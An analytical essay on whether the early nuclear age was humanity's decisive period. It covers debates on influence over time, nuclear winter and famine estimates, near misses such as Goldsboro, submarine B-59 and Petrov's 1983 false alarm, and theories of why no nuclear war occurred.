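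Mogensen finds it odd that influence should rise over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. He thinks the argument depends on a distinction between direct spending and investment that MacAskill never makes clear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count lasting changes in values as direct spending. The Pugwash conferences are hard to classify in these terms. Cyrus Eaton paid for a meeting in 1957 that might have reduced the danger immediately, but that also started an organisation that still exists. The later effects of his money add to the influence of the 1950s only if it counts as direct spending.

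It is also unclear whose beliefs should count. MacAskill says the probabilities in his definition are those of the person making the comparison today. In that case, ignorance in 1600 did not reduce the good that people could have done, only the chance that they would do it. Mogensen suggests asking what people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, given their own beliefs, and then judging the result by present knowledge. Russell is an unusually clear case because he did try. Giving him more resources could have done great harm in 1948, when he favoured an ultimatum to Moscow, or great good in 1955, when he was bringing scientists from both blocs together.

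### How long the decisive period lasts

Parfit and Ord write about a period of centuries. MacAskill's 2020 paper compares people alive today with everyone who comes later, because someone choosing between acting now and saving needs to know about the present. He acknowledges that this makes his version bolder than Parfit's, and accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. Einstein and Russell usually wrote about their own generation, and sometimes about the next few years.

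The conclusions we can draw from the survival of the atomic scientists' generation depend on the length of the period said to be decisive. MacAskill argues that people have a poor record of judging the importance of their own times, and that anyone who makes such a claim today should take that record into account. The atomic scientists seem to belong in that record, because they said their generation would decide whether humanity survived, and no nuclear war came. Others now say the same about the present. If the period is a single generation, these are two separate claims, and a sceptic can cite the first as a reason to doubt the second.

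If the dangerous period began in 1945 and will last three centuries, people who said in 1950 that humanity had entered its decisive period were making the same claim about the same period as people who say so in 2026. Nobody can know yet whether humanity will get through it, so the 1950 claim cannot be treated as a failed prediction that casts doubt on the 2026 one.

This defence gives up part of what Einstein and Russell wanted to say. Eighteen years is 6 per cent of three centuries, so if the danger were spread evenly, their generation would have faced only a small share of it. For those years to stand out, either the risk must have been unusually high or people must have had an opportunity that was later lost. International ownership of the nuclear industry is the obvious candidate, but its chances were probably poor from the start, so even the people best placed to bring it about may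 have had little influence.

A period of centuries also makes the claim hard to refute, because a believer can extend the period each time a generation survives. Parts of the claim can still be tested. A prediction with a date, such as C. P. Snow's ten-year forecast, can fail even if the longer danger is real. If nuclear weapons could never have caused an existential catastrophe, the dangerous period did not begin with them. Einstein and Russell would then have been wrong about the bomb, even if some later technology made the century as dangerous as they believed.

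## Could a nuclear war have ended humanity?

Blast and fire kill people near a nuclear explosion, fallout kills people downwind of it, and soot in the upper atmosphere could starve people on other continents. Einstein and Russell knew about blast, fire and fallout when they warned that a war might end the human race. Nobody had yet described the danger from soot, but most estimates that a nuclear war would kill billions of people now depend on it.

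### What American planners expected

The flash from a nuclear explosion can set fire to things kilometres away, and the blast wave that follows flattens buildings and starts more fires. The fires may merge into a firestorm, as they did at Hiroshima, in which hot air rises over the city and draws in wind from all sides. Blast and fire could destroy every large city in the countries at war, but they wouldn't reach places far from any target.

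In June 1959 a subcommittee of the US Congress held hearings on an imaginary attack on the United States by 263 bombs with a combined yield of about 1,450 megatons. The estimated toll was roughly 50 million Americans dead and 20 million injured. Kahn's table, published the following year, gave a recovery time of 20 years for a war that killed 40 million Americans and 50 years for one that killed 80 million. By his reckoning, the country would have recovered from the 1959 attack within a lifetime. The death figures in both the hearings and the table covered only Americans.

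Secret estimates for the rest of the world were much higher. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on American war plans in 1961, described them in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). That spring the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people their plan for general war would kill. They answered 325 million in the Soviet Union and China within six months. In a second answer, they added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million in Western Europe and up to 100 million in neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. The total was about 600 million, a fifth of the world's population, not counting anyone killed by Soviet weapons.

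About a third of those deaths would have been in countries that the United States was not attacking, mostly from fallout carried on the wind, so Russell was right to tell neutral countries that a war would not spare them. But by the planners' estimate, four fifths of humanity would still have survived.

### How far fallout could reach

Fallout is worst when a bomb explodes close enough to the ground to suck up soil. Radioactive remains of the split nuclei stick to the particles. The heavier particles land within about a day, and the finest can stay in the upper atmosphere for months or years. Most of the radioactivity fades quickly in the meantime. If R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after t hours is roughly

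R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

The radiation dose rate from fallout falls to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. People downwind may survive if they can stay in a good shelter for those two weeks. Particles that circle the world lose most of their radioactivity before they land, though some long-lived substances, such as strontium-90, remain and cause cancers for decades.

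Bravo showed how large the deadly area downwind could be. Torres reports that its fallout covered roughly 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and quotes a 1955 American civil-defence booklet acknowledging that people a few miles from a target could no longer assume they were safe. About 430 bombs like Bravo, perfectly spread out, could have covered the mainland United States with fallout. Covering all the land on earth would have taken about 8,000, with a combined yield of some 120,000 megatons, more than nine times that of the whole American stockpile in 1962. This rough calculation suggests that ordinary fallout could devastate a continent without killing everyone on the others.

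In 1950, Szilard described a bomb designed to produce longer-lasting fallout. Its added material, most obviously cobalt, would stay radioactive for about five years, long enough to settle over the whole earth. He calculated that exploding about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would produce enough of this material to kill everybody. Fusing that much hydrogen would release at least 10,000 megatons, similar to the combined yield of the American stockpile in 1962. Szilard wanted to show what was becoming possible, and no country is known to have built such a weapon. Wind and rain would have spread the dust unevenly, leaving some places with much less than the average dose. The cobalt bomb shows that people could perhaps have built a weapon capable of killing everyone, but it doesn't show that a war with the weapons they had would have done so.

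In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of a war of 10,000 megatons, close to the scale of the arsenals of the early 1960s. The study predicted serious damage to the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, but concluded that the human species would probably survive. It did not cover smoke from burning cities.

### Soot, cold and famine

The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention in 1982 to the smoke a nuclear war would produce. The next year a group that included Carl Sagan published the first calculations of a "nuclear winter". Burning cities produce black soot, and a strong enough fire carries it into the stratosphere. Rain would wash soot out of the lower air within weeks, but the stratosphere is above the clouds, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes the air around it rise further.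 Less light reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail, even in countries far from the war.

Later studies in the 1980s found less extreme cooling than the first, but confirmed that a war between the superpowers could chill the whole planet. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) summarises a 2007 simulation in which 150 million tonnes of smoke cooled much of the farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China by about 20°C for two summers. A decade later, the cooling was still about half as great.

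In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would go hungry after nuclear wars of different sizes. They used population figures from 2010, when the countries in their study had 6.7 billion people.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
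| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last row represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, and the other rows represent wars between India and Pakistan. In the largest war, famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the bombs. Calorie production from the main crops falls by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

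These death tolls depend on what people do. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food and would have eaten their stores by the second year. They left out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, which could save lives. But they also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from ultraviolet light. They assumed that each country would share out its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which few governments could manage after such a war.

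Ozone loss would do further harm, though on a smaller scale. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation (2026)* estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, with effects lasting a century.

### The dispute over how much soot would rise

Scientists broadly agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the earth, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. They found that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million would rise high enough to last. The table gives 5 million tonnes for the same number of bombs, 25 times as much.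 Reisner's team thought significant global cooling highly unlikely.

Critics replied that the team had modelled an area based on suburban Atlanta, with too little to burn, and that dense Asian cities would feed much stronger fires. Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the outcome depended on the fuel. Soot from well-fuelled fires rose high enough to cool the globe, while soot from weaker fires stayed low and rain removed it. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it further, as the models predict. But those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, so they are weaker evidence for the quantities of soot in the models than for the lifting.

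In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observes that views have long divided by employer, with university scientists and civilian agencies usually finding severe effects and the weapons laboratories usually doubting them. He suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy that includes striking first, because soot from a successful attack might still starve the attacker's own country. His suspicion is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it does not show that Reisner's figures are wrong. The Livermore result also fits neither side's usual position.

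Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review. The committee ran no models and did not study fallout. It found especially large uncertainties about the fires and about how societies would respond. Nobody knows, for example, how well the rubble of a modern city burns or how much of the soot would be removed by rain. The committee also pointed out that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the bombs to the harvests. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist today, and that some assumed both sides would use all their weapons. The committee thought they were more likely to use about half. Its largest scenario for future research has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the last row of the table.

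The United Nations is preparing a broader assessment that will include radiation. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 and expects its report in 2027. The Japan Times reported that at the panel's first meeting, in September 2025, Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bombing, hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The famine estimates published so far do not predict human extinction.

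### A war with the weapons of 1962

Modern simulations mostly use the arsenals of the 1980s or later, so their results don't apply directly to the Cuban crisis. The roughly 3,500 American weapons ready to use in October 1962 had about fourteen times the combined yield of the 4,400 weapons in the table's last row. They could have flattened at most about five times the area, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the weapon's yield. That still seems more than enough to burn the main cities of the Soviet Union and China.

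But area is a poor predictor of soot. Many of the weapons were aimed at airfields and other military targets, and several were often assigned to the same target. About a billion people lived in cities in the early 1960s, compared with more than four billion now, so cities held less material to burn. The Soviet Union could have delivered far fewer weapons to American cities, though hundreds more could have hit Europe. A severe nuclear winter was therefore possible in 1962, but applying the death toll from a modern simulation would be misleading.

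### From billions of deaths to extinction

Even in the worst case in the table, about a billion people would have enough to eat. The modellers found that Australia would do much better than most countries, because the cooling would do little harm to its wheat, and that New Zealand would also suffer less. They expected refugees to head for both. Torres adds that people live in Siberia, the Amazon and the middle of the Pacific. Torres concludes that Russell and Einstein had good reason to fear extinction, given the science of their day, but that the fear was overblown. Tegmark warns that the arsenals are so large that the survival of *most* people can't be guaranteed, which could be true even if extinction were almost impossible.

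Extinction would need something more, such as a much longer period of cold, or wars and epidemics that killed the scattered survivors. MacAskill doubts that even a large asteroid, which would also darken the sky, would kill everyone. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans live in more varied places and can plan for the cold.

A collapse of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, and MacAskill thinks recovery very likely. People invented farming independently in several places and went from farming to industry in a few thousand years, which is short compared with the half a million years a typical mammal species lasts. Survivors would not lack coal, since one American mine still holds more than the whole world burned between 1770 and 1830. But no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so there is no example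 of recovery from such a collapse.

The available probability estimates are informed guesses. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century at about 1 in 1,000. That figure accounts for the possibility that no war happens. If the chance of a full-scale war were 10 per cent, his estimate would imply that such a war had a 1 in 100 chance of ruining humanity's future. Parfit remarked in 2015 that nuclear war would probably not end human history, but he gave no figure or argument for this.

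In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074 per cent chance that they would cause extinction. The median nuclear specialist gave 8 per cent and 0.55 per cent. Dividing each group's second figure by its first suggests that a war that deadly would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction according to the superforecasters, and 7 per cent according to the specialists. Dividing medians is only approximate, and no one can check such forecasts against a record of similar events.

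### Being right for the wrong reason

Russell thought fallout from a hydrogen-bomb war might kill people everywhere. If the famine estimates are roughly correct, he was right that such a war could kill most people in countries that took no part, but the main cause would be famine caused by soot. He could not have known about the soot, so he deserves only part of the credit for his prediction.

He also had a better reason, which was that nobody knew how far the particles might spread. The Bravo test had surprised even the bomb's designers. If experts had just underestimated a new weapon that badly, they had probably missed other effects as well, and in fact nobody had yet accounted for soot or damage to the ozone layer. This was a good reason to fear unknown effects, but it didn't support his claim that the best authorities thought extinction quite likely.

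Russell's mistake in blaming fallout also mattered for policy. Governments can reduce fallout by exploding bombs high in the air or by designing them to get less of their energy from fission, but bombs exploded high over cities would still start enormous fires. A government that accepted Russell's explanation could therefore have made a war less radioactive while leaving neutral countries just as exposed to famine.

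### How much of the alarm was false

A war with the weapons of 1950 could not have killed everyone, and one with the weapons of 1962 very probably would not have. People who call the warnings a false alarm therefore have a strong case about extinction, but a much weaker one if they mean that the stakes were ordinary. American planners expected their own weapons alone to kill 600 million people, and that estimate did not include deaths from famine, which they did not foresee.

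Rejecting the decisive-generation claim on severity alone also requires confidence that civilisation would have recovered, and even a small doubt matters. Suppose a full-scale war in those years had a 1 in 5 chance of happening and, if it happened, a 1 in 50 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The combined risk would have been 1 in 250 in less than two decades, four times Ord's upper limit for the natural risk over a century. If the chance of war was instead 1 in 1,000, the combined risk falls to 1 in 50,000, and the false-alarm reading looks much more plausible.

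## How close nuclear war came

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can estimate how likely one was by counting past cases. The best substitute is the record of near misses, meaning accidents, false warnings and crises that could have led to nuclear use. The record is long, but in many incidents several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

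### What has to go wrong

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes two routes to war. A government may knowingly launch the first nuclear strike because it feels threatened, usually during a war or crisis. Or it may launch in response to a nuclear attack that it wrongly believes has begun.

The engineer Martin Hellman split the deliberate route into four steps, using the Cuban crisis as his model. Something sets off a confrontation, it becomes a crisis, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting escalates to full-scale war. For the mistaken route, Barrett and other colleagues traced how an alarm moves up the American chain of command. Every alarm leads to a first conference of officers. If they can't dismiss it, they call a second conference to assess the threat, then a third that brings in the president, who decides whether to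 launch. War starts this way only if every check fails. In October 1960, in one of the errors Russell later publicised, an American radar station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for Soviet missiles. Officers doubted the alarm partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

An accidental explosion would start a war only if a government mistook it for an attack and responded before learning what had happened.

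### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers flying around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all.

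The fall from the aircraft set off much of the sequence that a deliberate release would have started. *The final switch* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, draws on a film by Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons laboratory responsible for arming and safety devices. As one bomb fell, its arming rods came out, its power came on, its pressure switches operated and its parachute opened. The impact with the ground triggered its firing mechanism, but one safety switch, which needed a 28-volt signal, had not operated. The film's narrator says that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

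Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, took the second view in a memo he wrote eight years after the accident. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it, and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. Jones found that three of the four safety devices had failed and that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had held. He thought an electrical short as the aircraft broke up could plausibly have bypassed that switch. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, he concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, although the government had long suggested that the public was in little or no danger. The Pentagon had already stopped those flights after another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

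Experts still disagree about how close either bomb came to exploding. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) published a Sandia report showing that both bombs were in the "safe" position before the crash. One was in the "armed" position by the time it hit the ground. According to an early summary of the report, quoted by Boing Boing (2014), this bomb could have exploded if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts. A fuller summary in History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* instead identifies the other bomb, which landed intact, as the one that came closest. The physicist Ralph Lapp had claimed that five of six safety mechanisms failed, while another physicist, quoted in *Brush with Catastrophe?*, doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident.

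An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a disaster, but it probably would not have started a war. The United States and the Soviet Union were not in a crisis that week, and the Air Force would soon have known that one of its bombers had crashed there with two hydrogen bombs on board. The same explosion during the Cuban crisis would have been much harder to explain in time to prevent a war.

### The submarine B-59, 1962

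On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. On 24 October it issued a notice that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal a submarine to surface. The State Department sent the notice to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said they had never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). American destroyers dropped practice depth charges while pursuing the submarine B-59 on 27 October, and it surfaced that evening, according to extracts from the destroyers' logs published in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002).

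No known document from 1962 describes what happened inside B-59. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board and told his story decades later. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes a submarine with almost no battery power, temperatures of 45 to 60°C and officers fainting one after another. After about four hours of explosions, a much stronger one shook the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to contact Moscow and thought war might already have started. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it for use, shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" Then he controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

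Another version places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov described American planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, blinding the captain with searchlights and firing more than 300 shells. He said the captain could have believed he was under attack and dived at once, but did not say that anyone had called for the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded another of the submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down. In Ketov's account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published with Arkhipov's talk, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

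Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. According to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine commanders did not believe in 2002 that Savitsky would have given such an order. If Ketov was among them, he had changed his mind by 2012. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention any incident on B-59. The Archive concludes that the commanders wanted to keep the incident secret, but the omission would also make sense if little had happened.

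It is also unclear what firing the torpedo would have required. The captains had oral instructions to use their nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. Lewis, Williams and colleagues write in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) that the submarines could fire without Moscow's approval, but that on B-59 three senior officers had to agree. The captain of another submarine, B-130, tried to impress his political officer by ordering his torpedoes prepared. The officer guarding the nuclear torpedo objected that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain later told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

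The evidence suggests that Savitsky, the exhausted captain, probably talked of using a nuclear torpedo and that Arkhipov helped to calm him. Thomas Blanton went further in 2002, saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Burr and Blanton judged that the Americans would have replied with nuclear weapons if Savitsky had fired, and American aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. But both governments wanted to avoid open conflict, and they might still have stopped the fighting at sea. Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch.

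In a better-documented incident that day, an American U-2 sent to sample the air near the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and two American F-102s took off from Alaska to escort it home. They carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and no device prevented a pilot from firing one without authorisation. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. American intelligence never detected the nuclear warheads in Cuba, which were there from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). An American invasion force might therefore have met nuclear weapons it did not expect.

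### The false warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Their sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, decided the alarm was false. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September and killed all 269 people on board.

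A retired Soviet general made the incident public in the 1990s, and nobody seriously disputes that the satellites gave a false warning. The account of what Petrov thought and did comes mainly from his later interviews. He recalled that five missiles seemed too few for a surprise attack, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that radar had not confirmed the launches. Tegmark writes that Petrov decided not to pass the alarm on, but Petrov said he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

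Tegmark argues that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol, and that some analysts think this might have led to nuclear war. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors would have had to believe him, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch without confirmation from radar. Because he stopped the alarm at the first step, no one can know whether the later checks would have worked. The incident shows that the danger of a false alarm was still present twenty years after the early nuclear age.

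### Collecting the cases

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear accidents and false warnings to compare two theories. The first is that good organisations can make dangerous technology very safe with training and backup systems. The second is that complicated systems sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups can add new failures. Sagan studied a few cases closely rather than trying to count every near miss. He found that the second theory better explained the alert of October 1962, the 1968 crash in Greenland and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

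One of his cases began on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard at an air base in Minnesota saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off an alarm meant to protect the weapons from sabotage. The intruder was probably a bear. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

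Later collections used different criteria, so their totals are not rival counts of the same thing.

| Collection | Cases | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, 2014 | 13 | Near use through misjudgement, excluding weapons accidents | Risk higher than most people thought |
| Tertrais, 2017 | 49 | 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents | Few or none came close |
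| Baum and colleagues, 2018 | 60 | Incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war | No judgement of closeness |

Lewis and colleagues listed 13 cases in their study for Chatham House, a research institute in London. Four date from October and November 1962. They left out accidents, such as Goldsboro, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought the two sides had escalated deliberately rather than through misperception. They argue that individuals often prevented the use of nuclear weapons by disobeying protocol, and warn that secrecy may hide many more incidents. The United States and Britain may look more accident-prone than other nuclear powers partly because they have released more information.

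The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reached the opposite conclusion in *On the brink* (2017). He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have almost always been careful, and that even the most serious incidents were not very close to war. The B-59 incident gives his view some support. If three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, Arkhipov was part of the safeguard and did not have to break any rule. Petrov's job was also to judge whether warnings were real. The stray U-2 is harder for Tertrais to explain, because the pilots sent to meet it had nuclear missiles and only their own discipline kept them from firing.

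The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962, but he treats the Cuban crisis as a real threat. His view fits the interpretation that humanity survived a turning point better than the interpretation that the danger was a false alarm.

### The odds participants gave

Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that during the Cuban missile crisis, the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war had seemed "between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the risk of the crisis becoming nuclear might have been as high as 1 in 100, which he still considered much too high.

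The two figures differ partly because they refer to different events. Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, and a war over Cuba might have ended before anyone used a nuclear weapon. If such a war had a one in ten chance of becoming nuclear, his odds would imply a 3 to 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. Both men's positions gave them unusual knowledge of American decisions, but neither knew about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines when he made his estimate. Knowing about them would probably have raised both estimates. Kennedy also did not know how anxious Khrushchev was to avoid a war, and knowing that should have lowered his estimate.

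### Why a count is not a probability

If each of n near misses had the same independent chance p of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used for Russell's small monthly risks. For the 13 cases in the Chatham House study, the result varies widely with p.

| Chance of war from each case | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 75% |
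| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% |

The number of near misses is therefore almost useless without an estimate of how dangerous each one was. They were not equally dangerous, and the four from late 1962 were not independent. Suppose those four count as a single event, the Cuban crisis, and each of the other nine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war. The total chance of war is then 34 per cent if the Cuban crisis had a 1 in 3 chance of leading to war, and about 2 per cent if it had a 1 in 100 chance. Nearly all the disagreement about the total comes from disagreement about how dangerous the Cuban crisis was.

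Hellman's four steps run into the same difficulty. He counted three possible initiating events in about fifty years, one of which became a crisis. For the last two steps he had no record to use, so he assumed that a crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, and that nuclear use had the same range of chances of becoming full-scale war. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges gives

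0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

So a crisis like the one over Cuba would have between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 4 chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. Most of the gap between Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates falls within this range, so the model can't be used to choose between them. Baum and colleagues add that even Hellman's first two numbers are uncertain, because there could easily have been one or five initiating events instead of three.

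Finding more near misses does not necessarily mean that war was more likely. More incidents mean more chances for something to go wrong, but a long series of false alarms that officers caught early is also evidence that the checks work. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the alarms were alike, because even a hundred false warnings in quiet years reveal little about how officers would treat one during a crisis. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks that a more complete list could still help set a lower bound on the risk, since classified files probably contain further cases. The list would need to include evidence of how close each case came to war.

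If the chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 1963 was only 1 in 1,000, the risk during the Cuban crisis was at most a tenth of Bundy's upper figure. That is hard to defend because a submarine captain may have called for a nuclear torpedo on the same day that fighters with nuclear missiles flew to meet a lost spy plane. A figure as high as 1 in 5 is also hard to defend, because it depends mostly on how the two governments would have behaved after the first nuclear explosion, a situation neither ever faced.

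## Why no nuclear war happened

Between 1945 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin, Korea and Cuba without fighting a nuclear war. Anyone who thinks humanity survived a turning point in those years has to explain how. Historians and political scientists have offered five main explanations. All five are consistent with the absence of nuclear war, so that fact alone cannot show which is right, but they have different implications for what else should appear in the historical record.

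| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Leaders are unusually cautious with nuclear-armed opponents and back down because they fear nuclear retaliation |
| Obsolescence of great-power war | Rich countries stop fighting each other whether or not they have the bomb |
| Public pressure | Governments give way on nuclear weapons when protest is strong |
| Deliberate restraint | Leaders refuse to use the bomb even when the enemy has none |
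| Luck | Some crises ended well because of events that nobody planned or controlled |

### Fear of retaliation

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited the peace mainly to bipolarity, the division of world power between two dominant states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he gave more weight to the weapons themselves. He argued that leaders had often started wars because they mistakenly expected to win with few losses, and that nuclear weapons made that mistake much harder to make. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularised the phrase "the long peace" in 1986, also gave nuclear weapons much of the credit, but he listed other causes too. These included bipolarity, spy satellites that made surprise attacks harder to prepare, and unwritten rules such as respect for the other side's sphere of influence.

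The economist Thomas Schelling explained how deterrence could work in a crisis. A threat to start a war that would destroy both countries is hard to believe when the dispute is over part of a city. But a government can take a step that slightly raises the risk of war, even if neither side wants one, and wait for the other side to give way. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, count accidents and leaders' self-control among the sources of that chance. Such a threat works only if the danger is real, so a crisis that deterrence ended peacefully could still have been very dangerous.

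In *Deterrence and the Cold War* (1995), Lebow and Stein use declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American officials to study the crises of 1962 and 1973. They distinguish the strategy of deterrence, an attempt to exploit the risk of war for political ends, from its reality, which is that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both sides. They argue that the strategy helped cause the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles led Kennedy to speed up the American build-up. That build-up, together with American missiles in Turkey, helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. By the time Kennedy publicly warned him not to, Khrushchev had already decided. Once the crisis began, fear of war pushed both men towards a compromise.

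A small Soviet force was enough to frighten the Americans. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union might land thirty warheads on the United States in retaliation, and insisted that no president would have accepted that. Bundy said if even one had hit an American target, "we would all be losers". Both men later campaigned against any first use of nuclear weapons, which may have coloured their memories.

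Other claims for deterrence are weaker. Truman said he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear threat, but nobody has found a record of one. In 1973 American forces went on alert to keep Soviet troops out of the Arab–Israeli war, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already ruled out sending them, so their absence doesn't show that the alert worked.

If deterrence kept the peace, Einstein and Russell were broadly right about how terrible a nuclear war would be but wrong that sovereign states with nuclear weapons would soon fight one. Their warnings may have helped, because deterrence depends on leaders taking the consequences of war seriously.

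### Whether the bomb mattered

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that there would have been no third world war even without the bomb. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The only two countries able to start another had both won that war and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open invasion. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily become a huge one.

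Mueller thinks American industry alone would have deterred Stalin from invading Western Europe. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots, so Stalin knew how much American factories could produce. Even if his army had reached the Atlantic, it could not have stopped the Americans from mobilising and returning in force.

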